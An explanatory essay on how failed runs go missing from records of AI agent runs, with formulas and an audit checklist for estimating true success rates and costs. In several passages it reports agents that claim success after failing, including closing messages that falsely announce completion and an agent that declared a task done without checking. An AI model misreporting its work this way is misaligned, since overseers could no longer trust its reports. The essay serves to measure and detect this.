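# How failures go missing from records of AI runs, and how to sample them

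## How a collection of AI runs comes to contain no failures

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to do things such as search files, run commands, change a database or book a flight. Companies and researchers keep records of what their agents did, and consult these records when deciding whether an agent is fit for a job. Many collections of these records include a run only if the agent delivered a result, or only if somebody accepted the result, so attempts that break down before that point leave no entry. Such a collection can show only successes for an agent that fails half the time, even if nobody has tampered with the records.

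### Tasks, runs and recording triggers

A task is a job to do, such as fixing a bug or refunding a customer. A run is one attempt by an AI system at one task, however it ends, and a task may take several runs to produce a usable result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, calls a run a "trial". It also distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

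An evaluation collection is a set of run records that people read to judge how well a system works. Some collections come from formal tests, where a program launches a fixed number of runs, so the expected number of results is known. Others build up through everyday use, with no number fixed in advance. In both cases, the contents depend on the recording trigger, the event that causes the software to write a record. The trigger may be the launch of the run, the delivery of a result, or a reviewer's acceptance of that result. Some systems also keep reflections for later use. A reflection is a written review of a run, usually by the AI system itself.

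### Ten runs through a log

Suppose a small company has an agent that reconciles supplier invoices, and that on one Monday the staff start it ten times.

| Run | What happens | Entry if the trigger is delivery | Entry if the trigger is acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The agent delivers a correct reconciliation | yes | yes |
| 5 | The agent delivers a wrong total and reports success; nobody notices | yes | yes |
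| 6 | The agent delivers a wrong total; the accountant rejects it | yes | no |
| 7 | The agent gives up because a supplier's file will not open | no | no |
| 8 | A clerk loses patience and stops the run after forty minutes | no | no |
| 9 | The software cuts the run off at its step limit | no | no |
| 10 | The machine runs out of memory and the run crashes | no | no |

A log that writes a record only when a run delivers a result has entries for runs 1 to 6. Run 7 ends with an honest message to the user instead of a result, so the program never reaches the line of code that writes the record. Runs 8 and 9 also stop before that line. Run 10 crashes, which kills the process that would have written its record. If the log numbers entries as they arrive, they are numbered 1 to 6, with no gap to show that four runs are missing.

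If a run is recorded only when its result is accepted, run 6 drops out as well. The five remaining entries were all accepted, and one is wrong. The agent succeeded in four of its ten runs, but the collection shows five successes out of five.

Retries can hide more failures. If the clerk reruns the abandoned job from run 8 on Tuesday and it succeeds, the log will make it look as if the agent completed the task on the first try.

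### A documented design: task reflection in AgentEnsemble

AgentEnsemble, an open-source Java framework for running agents, has a feature with this kind of trigger. The feature's design document, *Task Reflection*, lists "post-acceptance only" among the goals. The agent executes the task, and automatic checks called guardrails examine the input and the output. If the user has set up a review gate, the result must pass that too. The software then writes to the agent's memory. After these steps, a language model compares the task's instructions with the accepted output and stores a reflection with suggestions for better instructions, which the framework adds to the prompt of later runs. *Self-Optimizing Agent Tasks*, a post introducing the feature, says that no reflection follows if the task fails, if a guardrail rejects the output, or if the review gate sends the work back for another try.

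Each stored reflection has a field named runCount, which the design document defines as the "number of times this task has been reflected on". AgentEnsemble's user guide, also titled *Task Reflection*, describes it more loosely as "how many runs have informed this reflection", and its sample code prints the number straight after the word "run". Anyone who sees "run 5" in a console window will probably conclude that the agent has started the task five times. If the ten Monday runs had gone through AgentEnsemble as one task, with the accountant as the review gate, runCount would be 5 after ten starts.

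The count could also be lower. When the reflection step fails, the software logs a warning and carries on, so an accepted run can go uncounted. The default store is held in memory and loses its contents when the program stops. The store files each reflection under a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the task's description, so rewording the description creates a new entry. In the design document's version of the store, a new reflection replaces the previous one for the same task, so the store has no list of runs to count.

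This design is reasonable for its purpose. Someone who wants to tighten the wording of a task can learn a good deal from output that passed review, and the developers call reflection a learning step, distinct from a quality gate. They make no claim about success rates. The store misleads only when someone reads it as a performance record and takes notes on accepted work as evidence that the work is always acceptable.

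### Three ways a failure can be absent

The invoice example loses its failures by different routes, and the route matters to anyone who wants them back.

Runs 7 to 10 were never recorded, so searching the collection won't find them. Any evidence of them is in another system. A test of agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, gives an idea of how many runs a collection can miss this way. The agents are supposed to finish by writing a status, success or fail, to a database. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) set aside 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped midway without writing a status. He could count them only because the benchmark kept the full history of every run. A log that recorded a run only when the agent wrote a status would have missed all of them.

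If the company uses the delivery log, Run 6 does have an entry at first, but somebody deletes it when cleaning up the log because the accountant turned the work down. People who build training data routinely remove runs this way, and for good reason, as *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through the command line, explains in describing how raw runs become usable examples. In one batch reported in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), an agent received 10,509 tasks. It declared 8,020 of them complete, correctly or not, and a judging step then kept 6,265 for the published training set. A user of that set sees only the 6,265 approved runs, and can learn that 4,244 other tasks are missing only by subtracting figures in the paper's appendix.

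Removing failures this way doesn't have to be permanent. For the training data behind *ZGCM-1* (2026), an openly published model for mathematics and search, the developers kept 11,653 of 11,944 raw runs from one source and labeled 8,488 as successful and 3,165 as unsuccessful. Anyone with that archive can make a success-only version and still have the failures. Someone who receives only the success-only version, like the invoice company, has no failures to examine.

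Run 5 is in the collection but has the wrong label. It is a silent failure, a run that failed while the agent reported success. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that draw mechanical parts, defines the term strictly. It counts a run as a silent failure only if the part is a valid solid that the software can display, the agent has explicitly claimed to be done, and the part fails at least one check against the specification. This excludes crashes and runs in which the agent doesn't claim to have finished.

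Tests can miss the mislabelling. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database job in which new, rebuilt and recovered tables all had to have the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete". But whenever a table's key was already of a certain composite type, the agent's code exited early and skipped the step that ensured the table had those indexes.

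How often agents claim success after failing depends heavily on the setting. Advani also examined 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that a program scores by checking the final state of the database. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs, 47% of the failed retail runs, and only 3% of the failed telecom runs. He suspects the telecom figure is low because the simulated customer in those tasks can check the current state independently, though one such domain is weak evidence for the cause. The labels come from matching phrases in the closing messages, and human readers agreed with them in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

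Two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever they had achieved, and Advani dropped them because their status field carried no information. Even when the software doesn't force that label, an agent may never report failure. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate a computer through its screen, compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 tasks and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 and never declared failure, so a log built on its own declarations would contain no failures, even though it left 71 tasks unsolved. Two agents are too few to establish that failure reports disappear as agents improve.

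### Truncation and censoring

Statisticians call data with missing observations of this kind censored if the number missing is known, and truncated if it isn't. Henrich and Klauer (2026), in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, explain the difference with reaction-time experiments in which participants must answer before a deadline. The data are truncated if the experimenter discards late answers without counting them, and censored if the experimenter records how many there were. *Truncated or Censored Data*, a chapter of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, gives the textbook example of a household scale that reports no weight above 300 pounds. A clinic using that scale has censored data if it records heavier patients as "over 300" and truncated data if it leaves them off the list.

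A colleague who sees only the six entries in Monday's delivery log cannot tell whether the agent ran six times, ten times or sixty, so the missing runs are truncated for her. If she then sees the job scheduler's count of ten starts, the four missing runs become censored, meaning she knows that they started but not how they ended. If she takes the six entries at face value, she will conclude that the agent succeeded in at least six runs and at most ten. The true number is four, which is below that range because runs 5 and 6 delivered wrong totals. The count of starts shows how many runs are missing, but it doesn't correct false entries in the log.

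The same runs can be censored for one reader and truncated for another. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied command-line agents on 240 tasks, using 21 combinations of language model and agent software, so they expected 5,040 runs. Only 3,843 were complete. The other 1,197, nearly a quarter, had ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of infrastructure problems, and the researchers left them out because they couldn't annotate incomplete records. Further filtering left 1,794 runs, of which 610 were successes and 1,184 were failures. A reader of the paper can work out how many runs are missing, but someone who has only the 1,794 files can't.

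A log that records runs only on delivery also makes the agent look faster than it is, because recent runs appear in it only if they were quick. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* describes the same bias in data from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In a sample of people who had died by 5 April 2020, those whose symptoms began on 20 March must have died in less than 16 days, and those who fell ill on 31 March in less than five, so the time from symptoms to death looks shorter than it is. Likewise, a run that began at eleven o'clock appears in a delivery log at noon only if it took less than an hour. Slower runs are added when they deliver, but abandoned runs are never added.

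The classic case of reasoning from survivors is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on American aircraft in the Second World War. Wald reasoned that planes hit in the more vulnerable parts were less likely to return and be counted, while the military was inclined to armour the parts where returning planes showed the most hits. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* traces this account to a note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis and warns that popular versions add a good deal to it. Wald's memoranda, reprinted in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), start from the number of planes sent out as well as the hits on those that returned. In his worked example, 400 planes went out and 380 returned, so he knew that 20 were missing. A log that records only the runs that deliver a result has no equivalent count of the runs started.

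## What a record of successes can and cannot show

In the invoice example, four of the six entries in Monday's delivery log are correct, which gives a recorded success rate of 67%. The agent's true success rate, successful runs divided by all runs started, was 40%. The gap depends on how likely successful runs and failed runs each are to enter the collection.

### The recorded success rate

Let θ be the true success rate and N the number of runs started. Each successful run has some chance *a* of entering the collection, and each failed run has some chance *b*. These chances are the recording probabilities. Out of N starts, about θN runs succeed and (1 − θ)N fail, so the collection receives about aθN successes and b(1 − θ)N failures. Dividing the successes by the total cancels N and gives the recorded success rate, *q*:

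q = aθ / (aθ + b(1 − θ))

The delivery log contains all four successes and two of the six failures, so *a* is 1, *b* is one third, and *q* is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%.

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and its log records 95% of successes and 10% of failures. Of 1,000 runs, 600 succeed, and the log records 570 of them. The other 400 fail, and the log records 40 of them. The log therefore shows 570 successes in 610 runs, a success rate of 93%. It is missing 390 runs, 360 of which are failures.

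The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 60% success rate is odds of 1.5. Dividing recorded successes by recorded failures gives:

odds(q) = (a/b) × odds(θ)

Selective recording multiplies the odds of success by a/b. In the last example, this gives odds of 9.5 × 1.5 = 14.25, or a success rate of 93%. If a disk fault wipes out half the log at random, *a* and *b* fall by the same proportion, so the expected success rate doesn't change. Missing runs bias the rate only when failures are more or less likely than successes to go missing.

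A reader who knows a/b can work backwards from the recorded rate to the true one:

| Recorded success rate | True rate if a = b | True rate if a/b = 2 | True rate if a/b = 10 | True rate if a/b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 29% | 7% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 66% | 28% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 66% |

The records alone can't show which column applies. Someone has to find a/b from outside the collection.

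The formula also assumes that every record is labeled correctly, so silent failures such as run 5 push the rate a reader sees above *q*. And *b* is an average over many kinds of failure, so it can shift when the work changes. Advani notes that in the AppWorld data, shopping tasks require the agent to place orders and make payments, where failure is harder to hide, while music and note-taking tasks mostly involve reading, so an agent can plausibly claim to have finished. A log that relies on the agent to report its own failures would probably catch a larger share of them in shopping tasks than in the other two.

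### Why more successes add no information

If the log never records a failure, *b* is zero and the formula reduces to aθ / aθ, which equals 1 for every θ above zero. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and one that succeeds 1% of the time both produce a perfect record, though the weaker agent needs more runs to log the same number of successes.

Statisticians express this through the likelihood, the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. A run in the collection is a success with probability *q*, so *n* records are all successes with probability qⁿ. When *b* is zero, that probability is 1 whatever θ is, so the likelihood is flat. A reader who began by thinking that 20% and 90% were equally plausible success rates has no reason to change her mind, however many records she sees.

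If every run had been recorded, the same 300 successes would be strong evidence that the agent rarely fails. An agent with a 90% success rate has about one chance in 50 trillion of succeeding 300 times in a row, and one with a 99% success rate has only about a 5% chance.

### 300 successes and no failures

Medical researchers have a standard calculation, the rule of three, for a series of cases in which nothing has gone wrong. If an event hasn't happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule at a time when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of endoscopic operations. It recommends the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

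The rule comes from finding the failure rate at which an unbroken series of successes would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If each run fails independently with probability *f*, then *n* runs all succeed with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so *f* is about 3/n. With 300 successes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%.

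That 1% is an upper limit on the failure rate among *recorded* runs. It applies to the agent's failure rate only if failures are as likely to be recorded as successes. Suppose the log records every success but only one failure in fifty, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.02. At the 1% limit, the odds of failure among recorded runs are 1 to 99. The true odds are fifty times higher, 50 to 99, which is a failure rate of about 34%.

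Counting runs gives the same answer. At a 34% failure rate, an agent needs roughly 450 starts to produce 300 successes, and about 150 of those starts fail. A log that catches 2% of failures would contain three of them on average, with about a 5% chance of containing none. So the same 300 records can support an upper limit of 1% or 34% on the failure rate, depending on *b*, the share of failures the log catches, which can't be determined from the records themselves. To lower the limit to 1% with this log, the company would need about 15,000 recorded successes without a recorded failure, and if *b* were zero, no number of recorded successes would be enough.

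The rule works in medicine when somebody has counted the patients first. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to ordinary beds and has seen no cardiac arrests after 100 admissions. The 100 includes everyone admitted, whatever their outcome. A log of accepted results is more like a count of only the patients who went home well.

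Drug regulators face the same problem with side-effect reports, which doctors and patients submit voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate how common a side effect is, and prefers the rule of three applied to the patients in the trials. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary, where no reports from 99% of a population is much better evidence that burglary is rare than no reports from 10%.

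*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who finds zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The equivalent check for an agent log is to pick a plausible failure, such as a crash or an impatient user, and trace how it would have got into the log.

### When the worse system ranks higher

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents. The first succeeds in half its runs, but its log includes every success and only 5% of failures, so its recorded success rate is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 95%. The second succeeds in 80% of its runs and has a complete log, so its recorded rate is also 80%. If the company chooses by recorded rate, it will pick the first agent, which fails two and a half times as often as the second.

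The ranking reverses well before recording gets that bad. The better agent's odds of success are 4 to 1 and the worse agent's are 1 to 1. If the worse agent's log includes only one in four of its failures, its recorded odds rise to 4 to 1 and the two recorded rates are equal. If the log includes a smaller share, the worse agent ranks higher.

If both logs have the same a/b, the better agent still ranks higher and the ratio between the two agents' odds is correct, because both sets of odds are multiplied by the same number. The recorded rates are still wrong, and they cluster near 100%. If *b* is zero, both agents show 100% and can't be ranked. For comparisons, then, using the same flawed log for every agent is safer than mixing good and bad logs.

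Two agents can have different *a*/*b* even when the same code writes their records. If a log depends on agents to report their own failures, *b* is zero for an agent that never declares failure, like the stronger one in *CURA*, and higher for one that often does.

### What a count of starts restores

Suppose the company with 300 recorded successes finds that the agent was started 500 times. If the log catches every success, the other 200 runs failed, and the success rate is 300 out of 500, or 60%. The company could not have estimated this rate from successes alone, even with hundreds of thousands more of them. With the total number of runs, the likelihood peaks at 60%, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64%.

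The 60% figure assumes that none of the missing runs succeeded. If the log records 95% of successes, then 300 recorded successes imply about 316 actual ones, and the success rate is 63%. If nobody knows how many successes the log misses, 60% is the lowest the rate could be for those 500 runs, provided that the 300 recorded successes are genuine. Narrowing the range requires estimating how many of the missing runs succeeded.

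### What successes do establish

A single verified success shows that the agent can do the task under the conditions of that run, which is enough for some decisions. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent scaffoldings the same job in an online code repository. A scaffolding is the software that passes a language model its instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. Two of the seven, pi and Tau, don't support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Both completed all four of their runs with ordinary command-line programs. The researchers concluded that this kind of work doesn't need MCP, and one of those eight successes would have been enough to show it.

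A few successes are weak evidence of reliability. Four successes in four runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence, by the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates. In another twelve runs with locally hosted models, Tau failed once.

A recorded success also has to be real. Alier Forment and colleagues inspected the repository after each run to see whether the branch, the changed file and the pull request existed, and whether the agent had reported the correct file count. An agent's own account can't replace such a check. Advani found from one agent's written reasoning that the agent didn't check the state of the environment, but argued that the action *should* have worked and then announced that the task was complete.

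A success also shows that a task requires no more resources than that run used, though it may require far fewer. In the scaffolding study, a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded under Tau with 17,416 input tokens (the units of text that a model reads). The same model also succeeded under another scaffolding, Codex, with MCP attached, but used 2,418,828. Someone who had only the second record would badly overestimate what the job requires. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that when runs were repeated on the same problem, the most expensive generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

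Records of successes are useful for learning how a task was done, including which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and in what order. They are less useful for learning why a run succeeded, because failed runs may have done the same things. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub. On SWE-bench Lite, the smaller of the two sets of tasks, between 94% and 97% of successful runs changed the same files as the reference solution, but so did between 73% and 81% of failed runs. Someone who saw only the successes could mistake finding the right files for the main reason those runs fixed the bug.

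### Length, cost and efficiency

Collections that overrepresent successes also distort averages. Suppose a fraction θ of all runs succeed, and successes make up a fraction q of the collection. If successful runs take S steps on average and failed runs take F, the average is θS + (1 − θ)F over all runs and qS + (1 − q)F in the collection. When q is higher than θ and failures take more steps than successes, the collection makes the agent look quicker than it is.

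Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs took more steps than successful ones, counting each thought, action and result as a step. SWE-agent's failed runs were 12.6% longer on SWE-bench Lite and 18.5% longer on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that people have checked for solvability. For OpenHands the differences were 31.0% and 82.5%. On Verified, OpenHands averaged 54 steps when it succeeded and 99 when it failed. From the paper's counts of 265 successes and 228 failures, the average over all runs works out to about 75 steps. A log of only the successes would understate that average by more than a quarter.

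Step limits may be narrowing that gap. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that OpenHands allows up to 100 iterations, each with a thought, an action and a result. Its longest runs in the SWE-bench data, successful or not, have just under 300 steps, about what that limit would produce. Without it, some of the failures would presumably have run longer.

Failed runs can be longer on average than successful ones just because the two groups contain different mixes of tasks. Suppose that easy tasks take 20 steps and hard ones take 60, whether or not the agent succeeds. The agent attempts 100 of each and solves 90 of the easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones. Its successes average 30 steps and its failures 55, although failing didn't make any run longer. The average over all runs is 40 steps, but a success-only log gives 30, because easy tasks make up three quarters of its records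 and only half of all runs.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found signs of this in 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failures were longer than its own successes, by between 14% and 112%. But when they compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. This second comparison is limited because it compares stronger agents with weaker ones, and each agent tried each task only once. A success-only log of one agent doing varied work will therefore probably understate the length of a run, while a success-only log of many agents doing the same job may overstate it slightly.

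The same data include 55 tasks that no agent solved, and attempts at them used 12.4% of all the computing effort. A collection of only successful runs would omit these tasks.

*EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents over several rounds of work, found that failing attempts produced more output than passing attempts at the same round. The paper notes that a difficult state of the code may cause both the failure and the extra effort. If so, stopping long runs early may not prevent failures. Whatever the cause, an average taken only from successful runs will understate how much output runs produce.

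A record of successes can misstate cost more than it misstates step counts. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents repairing bugs that need changes in several places, failed attempts cost between 1.3 and 5.4 times as much as successful ones. One agent, Gemini-cli, spent 87.7% of its total cost on failures, so a record of its successes would cover about an eighth of the spending. Alier Forment and colleagues found that the median failed run used roughly twice as many input tokens as the median completed one, though they had only six failures among 46 runs.

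Those researchers still calculate the cost of a job from completed runs only. They argue that an average over successes and failures describes neither, since a failed run delivers nothing for its cost. This is sensible in their paper because they publish the cost of the failures separately. In the runs with MCP attached, 12.9% of the money was spent on runs that didn't complete the task. That share can't be calculated from a log that records only successes.

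For someone paying the bills, total spending divided by the number of successes is more useful. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), a study of agents that write and repair low-level programs for AI chips, uses this measure with tokens in place of money. The study counts tokens from failed attempts but records runs cut short by infrastructure faults separately. Counting failed attempts matters here because in one arm, agents made three attempts at each of 27 programs, and only 21 of the 81 attempts succeeded.

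The average cost per success is the average cost of a successful run plus (1 − θ)/θ times the average cost of a failed one. If a successful run costs $1 and a failed run costs $2, the company in the 500-start example spends $300 on successes and $400 on failures. That is $2.33 per usable result, while a log of only the successful runs would show $1.

Efficiency scores have the same problem. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent by the share of the information it gathered that it needed for its answer. The main results cover only runs that reached the correct answer. The paper acknowledges that this may introduce survivorship bias, so it also scores the failed runs in an appendix. All eight agents with any successes scored lower on their failures. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini scored almost the same on successful runs, at 93.3 and 93.8 out of 100, but 84.9 and 88.8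 on failed runs. In the appendix table, two of the four models doing the scoring have identical figures for four agents, which looks like a copying error, so gaps of a point or two deserve little weight.

The ninth agent, Mistral 7B, never reached a correct answer and so had no efficiency score in the main results. It scored 95 on its failures, higher than any other agent. This is probably because it tended to stop when it judged that it couldn't continue, and so gathered too little to waste much. Kim and colleagues suggest multiplying efficiency by accuracy, which would put Mistral 7B last, since its overall accuracy was under 2%.

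## Finding where failures drop out of an existing collection

Working out what share of failures a log records requires figures from outside the log, and other systems often have them. A job scheduler lists the jobs it started, a model provider bills for usage, and a benchmark has a fixed number of tasks. An auditor compares these figures with the number of records at each point where a run can go missing, from the choice of task to the published files.

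### Following a run from the task to the published file

| Stage | What can vanish | Sign | Counts to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task choice | Tasks that people no longer give the agent | The log has only kinds of work the agent does well | Jobs of each kind that came in; jobs that went to the agent |
| Launch | Runs that die before logging begins | Gaps in numbers assigned at launch | Starts in the scheduler; entries in the log |
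| Crash | Runs whose process died before writing a record | Model calls that belong to no recorded run | Crashes in the server's error log; runs marked as crashed |
| Timeout | Runs that hit a time, step or spending limit | No recorded run is as long as the limit | Cut-offs in the agent software; runs marked as timed out |
| User departure | Runs that a user stopped or walked away from | Every session in the log has a result | Sessions opened; sessions with a result |
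| Retry | Failed attempts at a task that later succeeded | Every task has exactly one run | Attempts; tasks |
| Review | Results that a reviewer rejected | No rejections | Results sent to review; results accepted |
| Filtering | Runs that a script or a person removed | Every task has the same number of runs | Runs before and after each filter |
| Publication | Runs left out of the release | Fewer files than the design calls for | Tasks × agents × repeats; published files |

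First comparing the number of runs started with the number in the collection saves time, because the stages in between need checking only if the numbers differ. Some collections, such as pull-request records, cover only the later stages, so evidence about the earlier ones must come from elsewhere.

Suppose the invoice company audits one month. The scheduler lists 200 starts and the delivery log has 130 entries, so 70 runs are missing. Of these, the server's error log shows 12 crashes, the agent software's records show 25 cut-offs at the step limit, and the user interface recorded 18 clicks on the stop button. The other 15 are unexplained. In some of them, the agent probably told the user it was giving up, as in run 7, and the staff may still have those messages. The accountant accepted 112 of the 130 delivered results. A collection of only accepted results would show 112 successes out of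 112, but the success rate is 86% of deliveries and 56% of starts.

The counts have to cover the same period and use the same unit. A run that starts at the end of one month may deliver in the next, and a scheduler that automatically retries failed jobs may list three starts where the staff remember one. It helps to check that the categories add up to the number of starts. Each start should be counted as delivered, failed, abandoned, crashed or still running, and any that can't be classified should be counted as unknown. Counting the unknown runs as failed, or leaving them out, hides how much the auditor doesn't know.

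### Signs in the records and on the bill

The quickest check is to list every value in the field that shows how each run ended. If several hundred runs all ended in success, the agent may be very good, or the software may have no way of recording any other outcome. One way to find out is to look in the code for a line that writes another value. Someone who can't read the code can instead start a run, stop it halfway and see whether an entry appears, then repeat the test with an impossible task and with the network unplugged.

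Gaps in the run numbers help identify missing runs only if the software assigns each number at launch. In that case, if a log contains only runs 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9, four other runs probably started and left no record. Renumbering the files before publication removes this evidence.

Run lengths can indicate that timed-out runs are missing. If the software stops any run that reaches 60 minutes, and the log has plenty of runs of 50 to 59 minutes but none of 60, the runs that reached the limit were probably left out of the log.

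A token bill too large for the logged runs is another sign that failures are missing, because providers charge for failed runs too. Suppose the 130 logged runs used an average of 40,000 tokens each, or 5.2 million in total, and the provider billed for 8 million. The extra 2.8 million would cover 70 missing runs of average size. But failed runs may be much bigger. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reanalyzed a public set of runs by teams of software-writing agents and found a median of 78,523 tokens for failed runs and 11,586 for successful ones. At that ratio of nearly seven to one, about ten missing runs would explain the bill, so you can't work out the number of missing runs from the bill alone.

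Part of the gap may come from how tokens are counted. Providers often store text they have already processed and charge less for reusing it. Masters and colleagues found that OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, includes these cached tokens in its input count, while Anthropic lists them separately. The two counts for one call can differ by a factor of two. An auditor should check that both figures count the same kinds of token, and subtract tokens from other uses of the account, such as testing.

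### What a tracing library keeps after a crash

Developers use OpenTelemetry to record a program's work as spans. A span covers one operation with a start and an end, such as a call to a language model. A trace is the set of spans that belong together. In an agent, one outer span typically covers the whole run, and smaller spans inside it cover the model calls and commands.

OpenTelemetry's standard components send a span to storage only after it ends. In the JavaScript version, the simple processor exports each span individually once it has ended. The Ruby version provides a function that runs when a span starts, but emptying the queue exports only ended spans. A crash therefore loses the spans in progress and leaves an incomplete trace. *Visibility Challenge*, a proposal in the project's specification forum, focuses on this problem.

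The outer span is the last to end, so it is still in progress when an agent crashes. Run 10 from the invoice example would leave some finished model-call spans but no span for the run as a whole. Anyone who counted runs by their outer spans would miss it.

An auditor can use the leftover calls to estimate roughly how many runs crashed, by counting the traces that have inner spans but no outer one. The developer svrnm (2021) reported in *Specify fallback behaviour when Span.end() was not called due to an error* that when an application stops before the outer span ends, the trace viewer Jaeger shows an "undefined parent id". The count can miss crashed runs, because OpenTelemetry recommends sending spans in batches, and a crash can destroy finished spans that are waiting to be sent. It can also include runs that didn't crash, if a filter discarded their outer spans.

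Many systems store only a sample of their traces. Random sampling, like random data loss from a disk fault, doesn't change the expected success rate, but keeping only traces with a final result does.

*Visibility Challenge* proposes exporting unfinished spans at intervals, so that a crash would leave a partial record. A team can also log each launch from the function that runs when a span starts, which is the basic idea of a run register.

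### Errors, timeouts and retries in evaluation frameworks

The software that conducts formal tests has its own rules for errors, so failures can go missing even when everyone knows the number of runs in advance. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes many of these rules explicit. It calls each test item a sample. According to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, an error in one sample stops the whole evaluation by default. This is inconvenient, but it makes an incomplete evaluation hard to mistake for a finished one. Users can instead allow errors in a fixed number of samples, a fixed share of them, or all of them.

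The effect on the score then depends on the scorer, the code that grades each sample. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes three cases. If the scorer reaches a verdict on the model, the sample counts in the denominator. If the scorer breaks down, it raises an error and produces no score. If it runs but can't reach a verdict, it marks the sample as unscored, and Inspect leaves the sample out of the metrics. An agent that gets 70 samples right and 20 wrong, with 10 unscored, therefore has an accuracy of 78%, although it solved 70 out of 100. Inspect also keeps a count of the unscored samples, so an auditor can add them back to the denominator.

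UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an optional setting that includes errored samples in the metrics. When it is on, Inspect grades what the agent achieved before the error and logs both the error and the score.

Retries need more care because they can hide errors that the agent causes. UK AISI's command reference *inspect eval-retry* says that the default is no retries, but users can request one or more. With this option for grading errored samples, Inspect scores only the final attempt. Most people would want that after a brief network outage. But suppose the agent itself causes an error in half its attempts, for instance by filling the memory, and the user allows three retries. The chance of four errors in a row is 1 in 16, so the recorded error rate would be about 6% instead of 50%.

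The same reference lists an option that leaves individual samples out of the log file, so an auditor of such a log will find only totals. According to the UK AISI changelog for Inspect, incomplete log files now raise an error, but older versions read them as empty. A script that ran on an older version could have counted a damaged log of 200 samples as having none.

Whether a run times out depends on how the framework measures time. Inspect has an ordinary time limit and a working limit, which UK AISI defines to exclude time the sample spends waiting, such as for a rate-limited model or human approval. Under the ordinary limit, delays at a busy provider can make a competent agent time out. Two collections with the same nominal limit can therefore cut off different runs.

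In its guide to large evaluations with LangSmith, a tool for testing and monitoring agents, LangChain suggests using a setting that keeps errored runs out of the log, then rerunning the missing examples and logging them to the same experiment. This makes sense for rate limits, network trouble and other temporary errors, which are what LangChain suggests it for. But it could also hide errors that the agent caused, and the finished experiment would look as if every example had worked on the first attempt.

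Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 popular repositories for testing and training agents, as it stood in April 2026. None of them reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. Nine keep some log of failures, which an auditor could count. Thirty-one drop failures without a visible counter, and eleven fold serious faults into the score itself. (These add up to 51 because one repository has two tests that behave differently.) The paper gives the code locations for behavior such as this:

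| Event | Repository | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | WebArena | Logs the error, moves on and averages the scores of the tasks that finished |
| Timeout | AgentBoard | Writes the timeout to an error file and adds nothing to the list of scores |
| Early exit, such as at a cost limit | SWE-agent | Removes the task from the file of results |
| Keyboard interrupt | mini-swe-agent | Can skip the step that saves the results |
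| Unreadable grade from a judging model | FastChat | Assigns a rating of −1, then drops all such ratings before averaging |
| Identical rewards for every attempt at a task | slime | Discards the whole group of attempts |

The last of these removes tasks on which every attempt succeeded, as well as those on which every attempt failed, so the remaining runs cover only tasks of medium difficulty.

Errors can also add failures to a collection, including false ones. Verifiers, a training library, gives a reward of zero when its grading code crashes, so a correct run can be recorded as a failure. ToolBench's search code takes the runs in which the agent gave up and marks a random fraction of them as valid, and these enter the training data.

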